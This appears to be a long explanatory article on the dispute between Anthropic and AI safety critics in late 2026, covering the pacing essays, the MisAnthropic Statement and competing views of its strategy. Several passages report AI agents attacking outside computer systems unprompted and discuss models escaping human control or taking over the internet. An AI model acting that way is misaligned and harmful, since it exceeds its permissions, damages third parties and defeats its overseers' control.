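# Anthropic's strained relationship with the AI safety community in late 2026

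## Anthropic, the AI safety community and the events of autumn 2026

Anthropic, the San Francisco artificial intelligence company that makes the Claude models, has more than 5,000 employees and has traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November 2026. Fear of what AI might do has shaped the company from the start. It had a safety team before it had a product, and its listing prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". For most of its five years, it counted the technical researchers and policy experts who share that fear among its closest allies. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026), a *Fortune* article published on 28 November, Nolan reported that some prominent figures among them had openly broken with the company in the run-up to the listing and had come to see it as a threat. Two days later, in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*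 (2026), Nolan reported that Anthropic had decided to delay the model and wrote that the company faced "mounting criticism" from its former allies.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at Anthropic's rival OpenAI, co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. "Anthropic is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community," he told Nolan, adding that many researchers he knows think it is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". His account of their views is secondhand and doesn't show how many people share them. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company remains true to its vision and has tried to get AI companies to compete on safety.

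### The community and the company's origins

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, writers, policy groups and funders whose main concern is preventing catastrophic harm from advanced AI. It includes campaigning and research groups such as the Center for AI Safety and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; the evaluation group METR, which measures what AI models can do and reviews developers' safety claims; and independent writers such as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. It also includes people who work at AI companies, including Anthropic. The community has no membership and no single voice, so anyone who writes that it has turned on Anthropic is generalising from those who have spoken up.

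The AI safety community overlaps with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that uses evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good. Effective altruists came to see AI as one of humanity's most neglected risks.

Anthropic's leaders had personal ties to that movement. A *Wall Street Journal* account republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima describes a group house where Dario Amodei, then an AI researcher at Google, lived with his sister Daniela, then a young executive at the payments firm Stripe, and her fiancé, Holden Karnofsky, who had founded a philanthropy that promoted effective altruism. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder who had failed to recruit Dario for the founding team in 2015, often visited. Both Amodeis later joined OpenAI.

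In 2021 they led a group of seven former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic. Several former employees told Nolan that the group left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflict between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach*, Altman's biographer, Keach Hagey, found plenty of evidence for the safety explanation, but also for personal slights, power struggles and a feeling of being overlooked, above all between Amodei and Brockman. The accounts differ on who had fallen out with whom, but in both of them safety was a real reason for leaving. That history partly explains the sharpness of the present quarrel, because critics now accuse the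 founders of much the same failure to put safety first that they saw in OpenAI's leaders.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes Anthropic's founding idea. He recalls asking himself whether to work in AI at all, and deciding that the size of the danger depended on how people built the technology. He reasoned that a company that built it carefully could lower the risk from its rivals' models as well as its own, because rivals would have to match its better practices. He calls this the "race to the top".

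People who found the idea persuasive came to work for him. Nolan reports that most of the early staff came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism. Some of the early funding also had ties to these communities. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested in Anthropic in April 2022, and the website Hustle Memo puts the amount at about $500 million. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had courted effective altruists before his fraud brought the exchange down. The bankruptcy estate sold the stake in 2024.

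Anthropic's alliance with the AI safety community was already under strain before the autumn. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) records that Amodei published a 19,000-word warning about AI in January, and that over the following months Anthropic loosened its own safety pledge, held back its most powerful model, called for a coordinated slowdown across the industry, released the model anyway and filed for a stock market listing. In June the White House forced it to withdraw its leading models temporarily. By September, some people took these events as evidence that Anthropic had made sacrifices for its principles, and others as evidence that it had compromised them.

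### The September essay

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. Developers train it in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns from very large amounts of data. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. A model can be both very capable and badly aligned, and safety researchers fear that combination most.

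Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means using AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. A model that writes code and runs experiments for its successor does part of this work. The process would be complete if each generation designed the next with hardly any human help. People mainly fear the speed, since engineers would have less and less time to examine one generation before it produced another.

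In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about how fast AI should advance, the first of which was recursive self-improvement (RSI). He wrote that progress had become drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He said this was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic. Left unchecked, he argued, RSI could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems, so developers should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". The words "if at all" set a high standard, and critics have since judged Anthropic's own conduct by it.

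Amodei's other reason was the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He granted that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he feared that within six to twelve months, a group of agents just as badly aligned and considerably more capable might take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He did not attach a probability to this. He also said that milder incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if this one had been its own.

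For these two reasons he argued for "pacing", by which he meant slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. Others had called for a pause as early as 2023, and Amodei still thinks they were wrong at the time. He had always asked what anyone would do with the extra time. He argued that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and could hardly deceive anyone, so studying them for alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models, he argued, about what goes wrong and how to prevent it. If slowing down gained even a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and researchers spent that time on alignment, he thought the risk could fall a great deal.

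An obvious problem with the argument is that a company slowing down alone may lose its place to a faster one. Two of the three steps in Amodei's plan are meant to address this.

The first step is for every frontier company to give embedded outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access to check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the alignment of its models, including how it trains them. Amodei named METR as an example of a suitable evaluator and pointed to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. He put this step first because a promise to slow down is worth little if no outsider can verify it. Anthropic committed to it immediately and unilaterally. According to Nolan's *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026), the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment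 teams and could publish their findings without its editorial control. Amodei wrote that they had begun work by late November.

The next part is coordination among democracies, in which their frontier companies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some of the most useful agreements would be legally difficult and would need government support.

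The last step is global coordination. The United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that the other side complies. They could start with something in everyone's interest, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. In his November essay, Amodei named China as the partner he had in mind and said the United States should maintain its export controls in the meantime.

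The only part of the plan that Anthropic could carry out by itself was letting outsiders in. The limits on speed depended on others agreeing to them. That order is defensible if one thinks a lone slowdown would achieve little. It also meant that in September Anthropic had committed to outside scrutiny but not yet to slowing down.

### From September to November

The essay appeared in the same week as a public resignation from Anthropic, and the pace of events barely slowed until the end of November.

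- 8 September: Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, as reported in MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).
- 12 September: Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*.
- 16 October: *Politico* revealed a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026).
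- By 21 October: Amodei had replied at length to a critique by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, a reply covered by Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*.
- 18 November: a coalition published the MisAnthropic Statement, announced in Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026).
- 19 November: Anthropic's shares began trading, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on RSI.
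- 30 November: Amodei published a second essay on pacing and put back the training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks.

Anthropic's standing suffered particular harm in October. In a post reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, confirmed that it had shared the draft bill with a small number of congressional offices. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) had already said that the text made the company's safety-first pitch "ring hollow". *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described the company, long seen as the one promoting safety, as now "on the defensive".

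Calvin's critique went beyond the bill. He listed nine things Anthropic had done, from vast purchases of computing power to changes in its safety policy, and asked in effect what sort of company it had become. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprinted Amodei's reply in full. Amodei thanked Calvin, wrote that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism "basically every day", and accepted that some of the nine were mistakes. But he rejected the general charge and listed choices that had cost Anthropic money and, he argued, made AI safer. Mowshowitz disagreed with parts of the reply but was delighted that Amodei had written it.

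### Three views of the company

Some people who think AI could kill everyone have stayed at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger was a safety lead there when he publicly backed Coxon's warning and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, as Nolan reported in September. Even people who agree about the size of the danger are divided over what a company that believes in it should do. Three broad views of Anthropic have emerged in the AI safety community.

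Anthropic's leaders and their supporters believe that building at the frontier is justified. They argue that if several companies and countries can build powerful AI, one company staying out will not stop the technology, but a careful company at the frontier can change how all the leading companies behave. Amodei says the strategy works if the overall risk from AI is lower than it would be had Anthropic never existed. He admits that a company at the front has more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the whole field.

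The harshest critics hold that Anthropic is not a safe AI company, and that its reputation for safety makes matters worse by winning it staff, investors and political trust for a race it should not be running. *The MisAnthropic Statement* takes this position. Many of its signatories come from outside the safety community, including the psychologist Steven Pinker and the legal scholar Laurence Tribe. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also signed. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, written under his username, So8res (2026), he says he is unsure whether it can be moral to build a technology that threatens everyone's life on the grounds that one would do it more safely than the competition. But he is sure that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it, and he thinks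 Anthropic's leaders fall short of that standard even if one accepts their premises.

Some people fall between these positions. They think Anthropic is better than its rivals but still not good enough, and they worry that it has drifted from its own standards. Mowshowitz credits it with bold stands, an unusual governance structure and a relatively strong safety culture, but calls that culture inadequate and some of the company's conduct deeply disappointing. He writes that a company can be the best available and still be "insufficient to meet the moment". He also identifies an assumption behind much of the disagreement, which is how hard it is to make AI safe. If the problem is hard but mostly requires competence and caring about the outcome, Anthropic looks like it could manage it after fixing its weaker operations. If the problem is much harder than that, being the most careful company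 at the frontier may not be enough, and he thinks things look "rather grim for everyone".

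## Anthropic's case for building at the frontier

Anthropic's leaders justify building a technology they consider dangerous mainly by the effect they hope to have on other companies. They argue that powerful AI will arrive with or without Anthropic, and that the danger depends on how people build it. In their view, a careful company that also makes money shows its rivals that they can afford to be careful too, and recruits, customers and journalists then press those rivals to catch up. The argument depends on all of these claims being true.

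### How the race to the top is supposed to work

Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, defended the starting point of this case in an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin. He argues that many of the players in AI don't want to slow down at all, some because they don't believe in the risks and others because they don't mind them. He therefore rejects the common description of AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would like to slow down but dares not do so alone. He expects that progress would slow only slightly if everyone who worries about AI left the field. On that view, a company that drops out loses its influence and achieves very little.

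Anthropic's case for building at the frontier assumes that developers' choices affect how AI turns out. Amodei rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He writes that whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on what safeguards the developer put in place and how it tested them. In his view, whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trained it, how well researchers can see inside it, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and that carefully built AI will be one of the best defences against AI that others build carelessly.

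Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this belief more than he argues for it. In *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, a critic who has argued with Anthropic's staff for years describes asking Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic how likely it was that aligning AI much smarter than people would require a pause of ten years or more. They agreed that a 15% chance would be high enough to change the argument, but Hatfield-Dodds put the chance at about 5%. The critic suspects that Anthropic's employees have biased reasons for such low estimates, but admits that proving them wrong was harder than expected.

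Amodei uses "race to the top" to mean showing that responsible practices are possible and letting competition spread them, not hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. His main example is recruiting. He says many people have joined Anthropic because it was known for a particular good practice, and when one of them accepts an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. He writes that "almost without fail" other companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have said so. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because it works through many separate decisions that nobody coordinates, and he thinks people underestimate it for that reason.

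This is plausible, since frontier companies compete hard for the same researchers. But the essay calls the practice only "X" and doesn't name the companies, so a reader can't check the story against what any of them did. Mowshowitz likes the idea and thinks its effects are usually good, but he has a small worry. Candidates need to fit Anthropic's culture to get a job there, so they may cite X to please the interviewers, which gives the rival an exaggerated idea of how much recruits care.

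In the October reply to Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz reprinted, Amodei called the forces behind the race to the top "hugely more effective" when the company applying them is at the frontier, and said he had learned this repeatedly. In a footnote to his November essay, he wrote more cautiously that the strategy still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. This is a much weaker claim than Anthropic's earlier remark that "you can't do safety from second place", which Calvin had criticized and which Amodei agreed the company could have handled better. If the strategy also works to some extent from behind, staying in front is justified only if the extra influence outweighs the extra speed.

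### Nine choices that cost money

Amodei's best evidence is what Anthropic has done. Calvin is chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, and Amodei answered his nine criticisms with nine choices from the past year that he said had been very costly to the company and good for safety. He listed:

- its part in passing SB 53, California's AI safety law;
- strict safeguards against biological misuse;
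- the delay in giving the public its Mythos-class models;
- *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay on regulation;
- its clash with the US defense department;
- support for export controls;
- a refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies;
- detailed published reports about its models and their risks;
- a gift of stock to a public benefit fund.

The Mythos delay is the easiest to check. Constantin reported that Anthropic had these models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. In the meantime, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The dates confirm the delay, but the size of the loss is his own estimate. Four months is a long time in AI development, and by October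 Anthropic itself was saying that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. The delay therefore gave defenders a little time to prepare and reduced a lead that was shrinking anyway.

The biological safeguards also burden honest customers. Amodei said Anthropic had seen worrying results in uplift trials, which test whether a model makes people better at dangerous biological work, and had blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons. He said the safeguards are so strict that biologists joke about them and rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against Anthropic. Mowshowitz calls them "crazy aggressive", though he counts them in the company's favour. Amodei trained as a biologist and went into AI hoping to speed up the search for treatments, so he has presumably felt this trade-off more than most chief executives would.

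More was at risk in Anthropic's clash with the defense department, which labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic has solved alignment*, a post by a critic, quotes the Pentagon as saying it was still talking to the company only because "we need them and we need them now". According to the post, Claude Opus 4.6 was then the only model cleared for classified military use. The post presents this as an example of Anthropic pursuing capability for its own sake. But it also supports Amodei's case, because a company with a weaker model would have had much less leverage to refuse.

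Some of the other items look less like sacrifices. In an earlier essay covered by Quartz, Amodei wrote that "we should absolutely not be selling chips" to the Chinese Communist Party. He may well be right, but Anthropic doesn't sell chips, and the controls hold back its Chinese competitors, so if the position has hurt the company, the harm was political. Supporting SB 53 also hurt Anthropic politically. Amodei called that support perilous at a time when AI regulation was very unpopular, and said Anthropic had argued for a stronger law than the one California passed.

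The published reports are a mixed case. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes a June report in which Anthropic warned that a breakthrough perhaps two years away could produce a model that escapes human control entirely, and urged its rivals to help build an international system of AI arms control. Few companies publish such warnings about their own product. But a company's warning that its technology may soon be immensely powerful doesn't necessarily deter investors.

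Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic gave up a lot in making the nine choices, and he doesn't think any of them was a scheme. But he thinks that in several cases Anthropic had to act as it did for other legitimate reasons, some of which the public can't see. For instance, releasing Mythos with weak safeguards could have led to an attack that customers and regulators blamed on Anthropic, so a purely selfish company might also have waited.

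In *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway*, Constantin (2026) described the company in July as isolated in nearly every argument over AI policy, yet still the most valuable startup in the world. Thompson (2026) offers a less flattering explanation for this combination in *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, arguing that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety lets it favour its business aggressively and even challenge the US government.

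Amodei's argument requires the nine choices to have been expensive enough to show that Anthropic is sincere, but affordable enough for a rival to copy without ruining itself. Anthropic's growth is better evidence that they were affordable than that they were expensive. Karnofsky's version of the argument largely avoids this problem, because he wants Anthropic to develop safety measures that cost very little and pass them on to everyone else. That goal is more modest and easier to believe in, but it leaves open what happens when a necessary precaution is expensive.

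### Supporters with reservations

The most careful defence of Anthropic comes from Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join it. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, when he left to help write the document that sets out how Claude should behave. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) explains his decision. He thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world, because a frontier company can do some important things better than outsiders can, and Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. It can study the alignment of the most advanced models and publish the results, demonstrate alarming behaviour, set good norms for the industry, push for the right regulations and pauses, and "freak out" at the right time. He judges that these benefits outweigh Anthropic's part in speeding up the AI race. He also feels worse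 about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic.

Carlsmith is explaining why he took a job at Anthropic, so he isn't disinterested, but his reservations go further than one would expect from a new employee. He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits and thinks Anthropic itself has a serious chance of playing an important part in that. He doesn't believe any company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), or that the medical and economic benefits currently justify the risk. The only acceptable reason he sees for trying is that someone else may do it anyway. He is also wary of any case for Anthropic that relies on the company doing the right thing when that would badly damage its business.

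He also points out a weakness in his own thought experiment. Imagining the industry without Anthropic means imagining what its staff would be doing instead. Many might be at other companies, in government or at non-profits, and he accepts that Anthropic may already be taking too much of the AI safety community's talent. This is awkward for the race to the top, because the more careful people Anthropic attracts, the fewer are left at the rivals it hopes to improve, or outside the industry where they could criticise it freely.

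A few critics grant parts of the case. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) calls the strategy deeply flawed but begins with the arguments for it. It accepts that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy and that Anthropic's models are obviously better aligned in everyday use than OpenAI's. It also says Anthropic has one of the very few fully worked-out plans for getting through the arrival of advanced AI safely, and that this plan might be the best available if the risk of misalignment were negligible. *A mistake too critical of Anthropic specifically*, a post by a former critic, credits the company with "expensive signalling" on safety. It argues that people who can't be dissuaded from working on making AI more capable should do it at Anthropic.

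Ivan Vendrov, a former Anthropic employee, is more ambivalent in *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (2026) than the title suggests. He sympathises with the company's founders, whom he imagines looking at one another in a tent at a desert festival in 2020 and concluding that nobody else could do the job. He grants that Anthropic makes "serious sacrifices" and that many people there wholeheartedly pursue the good. But he thinks an organisation of thousands can't hold on to anything as subtle as the actual good. In his account, Anthropic accumulates power but must still look like the good guys to its own staff, the thinkers it admires and history. He says that when he was there, its policy team explicitly aimed to become the US government's most trusted adviser on AI, and he thinks it is on track to succeed.

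Vendrov means this as a criticism, but it also describes a way the strategy could work. If Anthropic behaves well because it wants the respect of people it admires, their criticism gives it some reason to keep doing so. The race to the top would then depend on outsiders with high standards, and the AI safety community's anger this autumn might be good for Anthropic. But the company could stop caring what these critics think, or seek the respect of people with lower standards instead.

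### Whether rivals have followed

Safety frameworks are the clearest case of rivals adopting an Anthropic practice. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which set out the safeguards and assessments its models would need as they grew more capable. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Meta and xAI now have frameworks as well.

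The order of events fits Amodei's theory but doesn't prove it. METR had been promoting the same idea to the whole industry, and Anthropic drew on its work. Governments also pushed for such frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish them, and SB 53 now requires them of the largest developers. Anthropic probably made it easier to persuade other companies by going first, since nobody could then say that no serious company would accept the idea. It's unclear how many of the other frameworks would exist without Anthropic. CA23 says Anthropic has "probably" improved some of its competitors' safety practices beyond what they would otherwise have been, which seems to me to fit the evidence.

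Anthropic's rivals copied the idea of a safety framework more readily than its hardest promise. The original RSP committed Anthropic to slow down or stop if it could not show that its models were safe enough. *Anthropic has solved alignment* observes that competitors were meant to adopt similar commitments and did not, and Anthropic has since dropped its own. Competition helped spread written frameworks because they are fairly easy to adopt, whereas a promise to stop could make a company lose its place in the race.

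Embedded evaluators may become another example. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended similar steps across the industry. He doesn't say that Anthropic's example led to the recommendation, and a recommendation doesn't guarantee that rivals will let outsiders in.

In other cases rivals have gone the opposite way. Some use Anthropic's biological safeguards to win customers from it, so ordinary competition rewards the less cautious company. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI has stopped supporting export controls while Anthropic continues to. The pressure to improve sometimes comes from rivals. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, publicly criticised Anthropic's tests for dangerous AI research abilities as inadequate. His criticism slightly supports Amodei's footnote, since it suggests that companies can push each other to improve whoever is ahead.

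### The race that rivals also copy

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, an early statement of its thinking, warned of the main danger in its strategy, that rapid progress in AI might set off competitive races. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic now encourages such a race itself, because heading for superintelligence while trying to raise standards gives other companies a reason to do both. He might accept this if the standards were high enough, but he considers Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate". He sees less reason for Anthropic to be first, since Amodei admits that the race to the top also works from second place.

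There is some evidence that Anthropic was once reluctant to push the frontier. Carlsmith writes that early investors seem to have got the impression that the company would not do so, and that it took costly steps to avoid it. He thinks the reluctance was genuine but later gave way.

Amodei calls the conflict between leading the field and speeding it up "a real tension". He says Anthropic has handled it imperfectly, but that its record vindicates the overall strategy. He argues that stopping would be neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that.

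The argument about authoritarian states is Amodei's strongest reply to people who want Anthropic to leave the field, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has to lead it. To show that, he would have to weigh the safer practices Anthropic has spread against how much it has sped up AI, and nobody has a good estimate of the speedup. GLM-5.3 also suggests a limit to how far those practices can spread, since a Chinese developer has little reason to care why an American researcher chose Anthropic over OpenAI. Amodei's answer to that is export controls and agreements between governments, which a company can argue for but can't bring about by example.

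Carlsmith thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race and devote itself to advocacy and public alignment research. He wishes he were more confident that it would recognise that time and act on it, given the strong commercial pressure to stay in.

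## The case that Anthropic is not a safe AI company

Carlsmith hopes Anthropic would recognise when to drop out of the race, but the company's harshest critics think it has been doing harm for some time. On 18 November 2026, a coalition of these critics published the three-sentence MisAnthropic Statement, which ends with a call to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

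*‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised the Statement. The centre's announcement said it had "joined" the coalition, although the Statement's website lists the centre's email addresses as its contacts. The discrepancy is minor, but people who accuse a company of misleading branding should expect scrutiny of how they present themselves.

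### Five charges in three sentences

In a preface to *The MisAnthropic Statement*, the organisers acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are also racing to build superintelligence. They say they single out Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company" and uses that reputation to advance its commercial and political ambitions. Someone could therefore sign without thinking Anthropic more careless than OpenAI, or even while believing that Claude is the safest model on the market.

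The Statement opens by charging that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI, "yet races to build it first". Nobody disputes the warning, and Amodei has written that recursive self-improvement (RSI) is starting to happen at Anthropic. According to Constantin's summary, the Center for AI Safety adds that the company has pitched RSI to stock market investors as a core advantage. It is harder to establish that Anthropic is racing to be first. Amodei has asked the whole industry to slow down together, which suggests that winning is not his only aim, although the leading company would also gain the most from an agreement that kept everyone in their present positions.

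The next charge is that Anthropic uses "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". Amodei probably wouldn't deny the facts behind it, since the race to the top relies on good practices attracting recruits and customers. Nolan reported that Amodei's sister Daniela, on the Nasdaq stage hours before trading began, stressed that Anthropic was unlike other technology companies, largely because of its "safety-first" culture. Promoting that reputation is deceptive only if the company's conduct doesn't deserve it, so this charge depends on the others.

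Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US and signed the Statement, thinks the reputation does harm either way. People ask her why she attacks Anthropic when there are worse AI companies. She replies in *Anthropic delenda est* ("Anthropic must be destroyed") that it is "if not the most evil AI company, the most insidious". She calls anyone evil who tries to build superintelligence without a scientific consensus on safety and the public's consent, so in her view Anthropic does the same harm as the rest. She thinks it does further harm, which she calls "safety washing", by persuading people that Anthropic can build superintelligence safely when nobody knows whether it can.

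She argues, against the idea of a race to the top, that the better Anthropic behaves, the more respectable it makes a project she thinks nobody should attempt. Anthropic could therefore do very little to satisfy her short of stopping. It's also unclear how much the company has reassured people, because its leaders have frightened many of them.

The signatories also accuse Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". In February Anthropic revised the RSP to drop its unilateral commitments to pause, and in October the leaked draft bill gave critics new evidence about its lobbying. Documents can largely settle both charges.

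They can't do that for the charge that Anthropic seeks power, the most serious of the five. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told the press that its members disagree about almost everything else but all fear a company that persuades itself "its own dominance is the greater good". On this view, the sincerity of Anthropic's leaders makes the danger worse, because people who doubted their own goodness would presumably be more willing to share control.

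Eleven days after the Statement, CA23 tried to work out what an attempt to gain power might involve. It infers from Anthropic's behaviour that the company plans to race to the most capable AI it believes it can control, then pause and spend its lead on alignment research. Anthropic would then let AI improve itself further and gamble on a "pivotal act", a single decisive action that prevents anyone else from causing a catastrophe. CA23 lists a possible reason for wanting Anthropic to have such power, which is that people today aren't very moral. But the plan requires a lead, and CA23 expects Anthropic's to be less than a month.

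This is an outsider's reading of Anthropic's conduct, so it is weak evidence of what the company's leaders intend. Amodei's published plan relies on agreements with rivals and governments. But these critics fear that those agreements will fail while Anthropic is ahead, which would leave its leaders to decide what to do with their lead.

### Who signed

The website listed 92 names on 18 November. *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reports that about 430 people had signed by the following evening.

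Judging by their titles, roughly a quarter of the 92 signatories work mainly on the dangers of advanced AI. Besides Hendrycks and Elmore, they include Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, Andrea Miotti and Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI, and the founder of PauseAI. Some of these people would probably oppose any company that builds frontier models. The work of academics such as Stephen Casper at Harvard, Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT and Mark Nitzberg at Berkeley doesn't commit them to that position, so their signatures are more informative.

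The other signatories come from many fields. About a dozen are mathematicians, including the Fields medallists Peter Scholze, James Maynard and David Mumford. The list also includes philosophers, two Nobel laureates, the novelists Joanne Harris and Chuck Wendig, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and a former prime minister of Nepal. Thomas Wolf, who co-founded Hugging Face, which hosts AI models that anyone can download, also signed. So did Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who founded a movement that wants people to build AI as fast as possible.

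They can't all have signed for the same reason. One signatory, the psychologist Gary Marcus, had told his readers in September not to worry about AI wiping out humanity within a few years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) complained that a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made the situation worse. Soares takes the risk of extinction seriously. PauseAI wants to stop frontier development, while Verdon wants to speed it up.

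The signatories can all agree with the wording because the organisers left out any specific demand, such as a pause, a law or a ban on RSI. An accelerationist can sign because they think the company seeks rules that suit itself, and Soares because he thinks it is building something lethal.

The list shows that the leaders of several well-known safety organisations were willing to attack Anthropic by name just before its listing, alongside people they normally argue with. It can't show what share of the AI safety community agrees with them, because anyone could sign through a form on the website and nobody counted the people who read the Statement and declined. None of the 92 listed a current or former job at Anthropic or METR. Jacob Coxon, Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, all sharp critics of the company, weren't among the 92. They may have signed later or never been asked, and Hendrycks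 says some groups were afraid to sign.

Mowshowitz's published opinions would not fit the Statement well in any case. In October he wrote that Anthropic sometimes does things he greatly appreciates, including some that require substantial sacrifice. The Statement's three sentences leave no room for that, or for the question of whether Anthropic changed a policy because it had learned something or because the old one had become inconvenient. Anthropic's staff can check a criticism that names one clear standard and shows how the company broke it. The Statement is better suited to lowering public trust in Anthropic than to changing minds inside the company.

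### Soares on the duty to change the circumstances

Nate Soares published a more careful argument on 19 November, the day the shares began trading. It rests on what the leaders of AI companies say themselves, not on anything Anthropic has hidden. They regularly acknowledge a sizeable chance that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity, and they excuse themselves by saying that they can't stop the technology from being developed but can develop it more safely than their competitors. Soares leaves open whether that excuse is good enough, and whether being paid billions of dollars for the work changes the answer.

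Soares argues that the excuse works only while other people are racing and nobody can stop them. People who rely on it are in effect saying that they wouldn't build superintelligence in a saner world, so he is confident that they should be trying harder than anyone to bring that world about. He concludes that taking on the work brings "an even greater responsibility to do everything in your power" to change the circumstances.

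Soares measures Anthropic against its own leaders' beliefs, so the company could be better than OpenAI in every respect and still fall short. Amodei could reply that his plan for pacing is an attempt to do what Soares asks. Soares would presumably want to know whether Anthropic had fully supported that plan in its lobbying as well as its essays. No company could literally do everything in its power, so the standard is too vague to settle whether Anthropic meets it. But Amodei publicly accepts a real chance of catastrophe, so he is poorly placed to object that the standard is too strict.

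Soares also calls Anthropic's communications "slimy". One of his examples is a September interview in which the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei, "Do you earnestly believe that AI could kill all humans?" In Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject to Coxon, who had just resigned, and insisted that Coxon's concerns weren't primarily about Anthropic. The closest he came to answering was saying that the "chance that things go wrong" was "not all that high".

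This matters to Soares because the circumstances will change only if voters and politicians want them to, and they need to know how dangerous the builders believe the technology is. By that reasoning, living up to Anthropic's ideals would include giving Cooper a plain yes or no. Evan Hubinger, who works for Amodei, had given a plain answer that same month and attached a number. Amodei's defenders could point to his long written warnings and to the company's prospectus, but far more people watch television than read prospectuses.

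### Jacob Coxon's resignation

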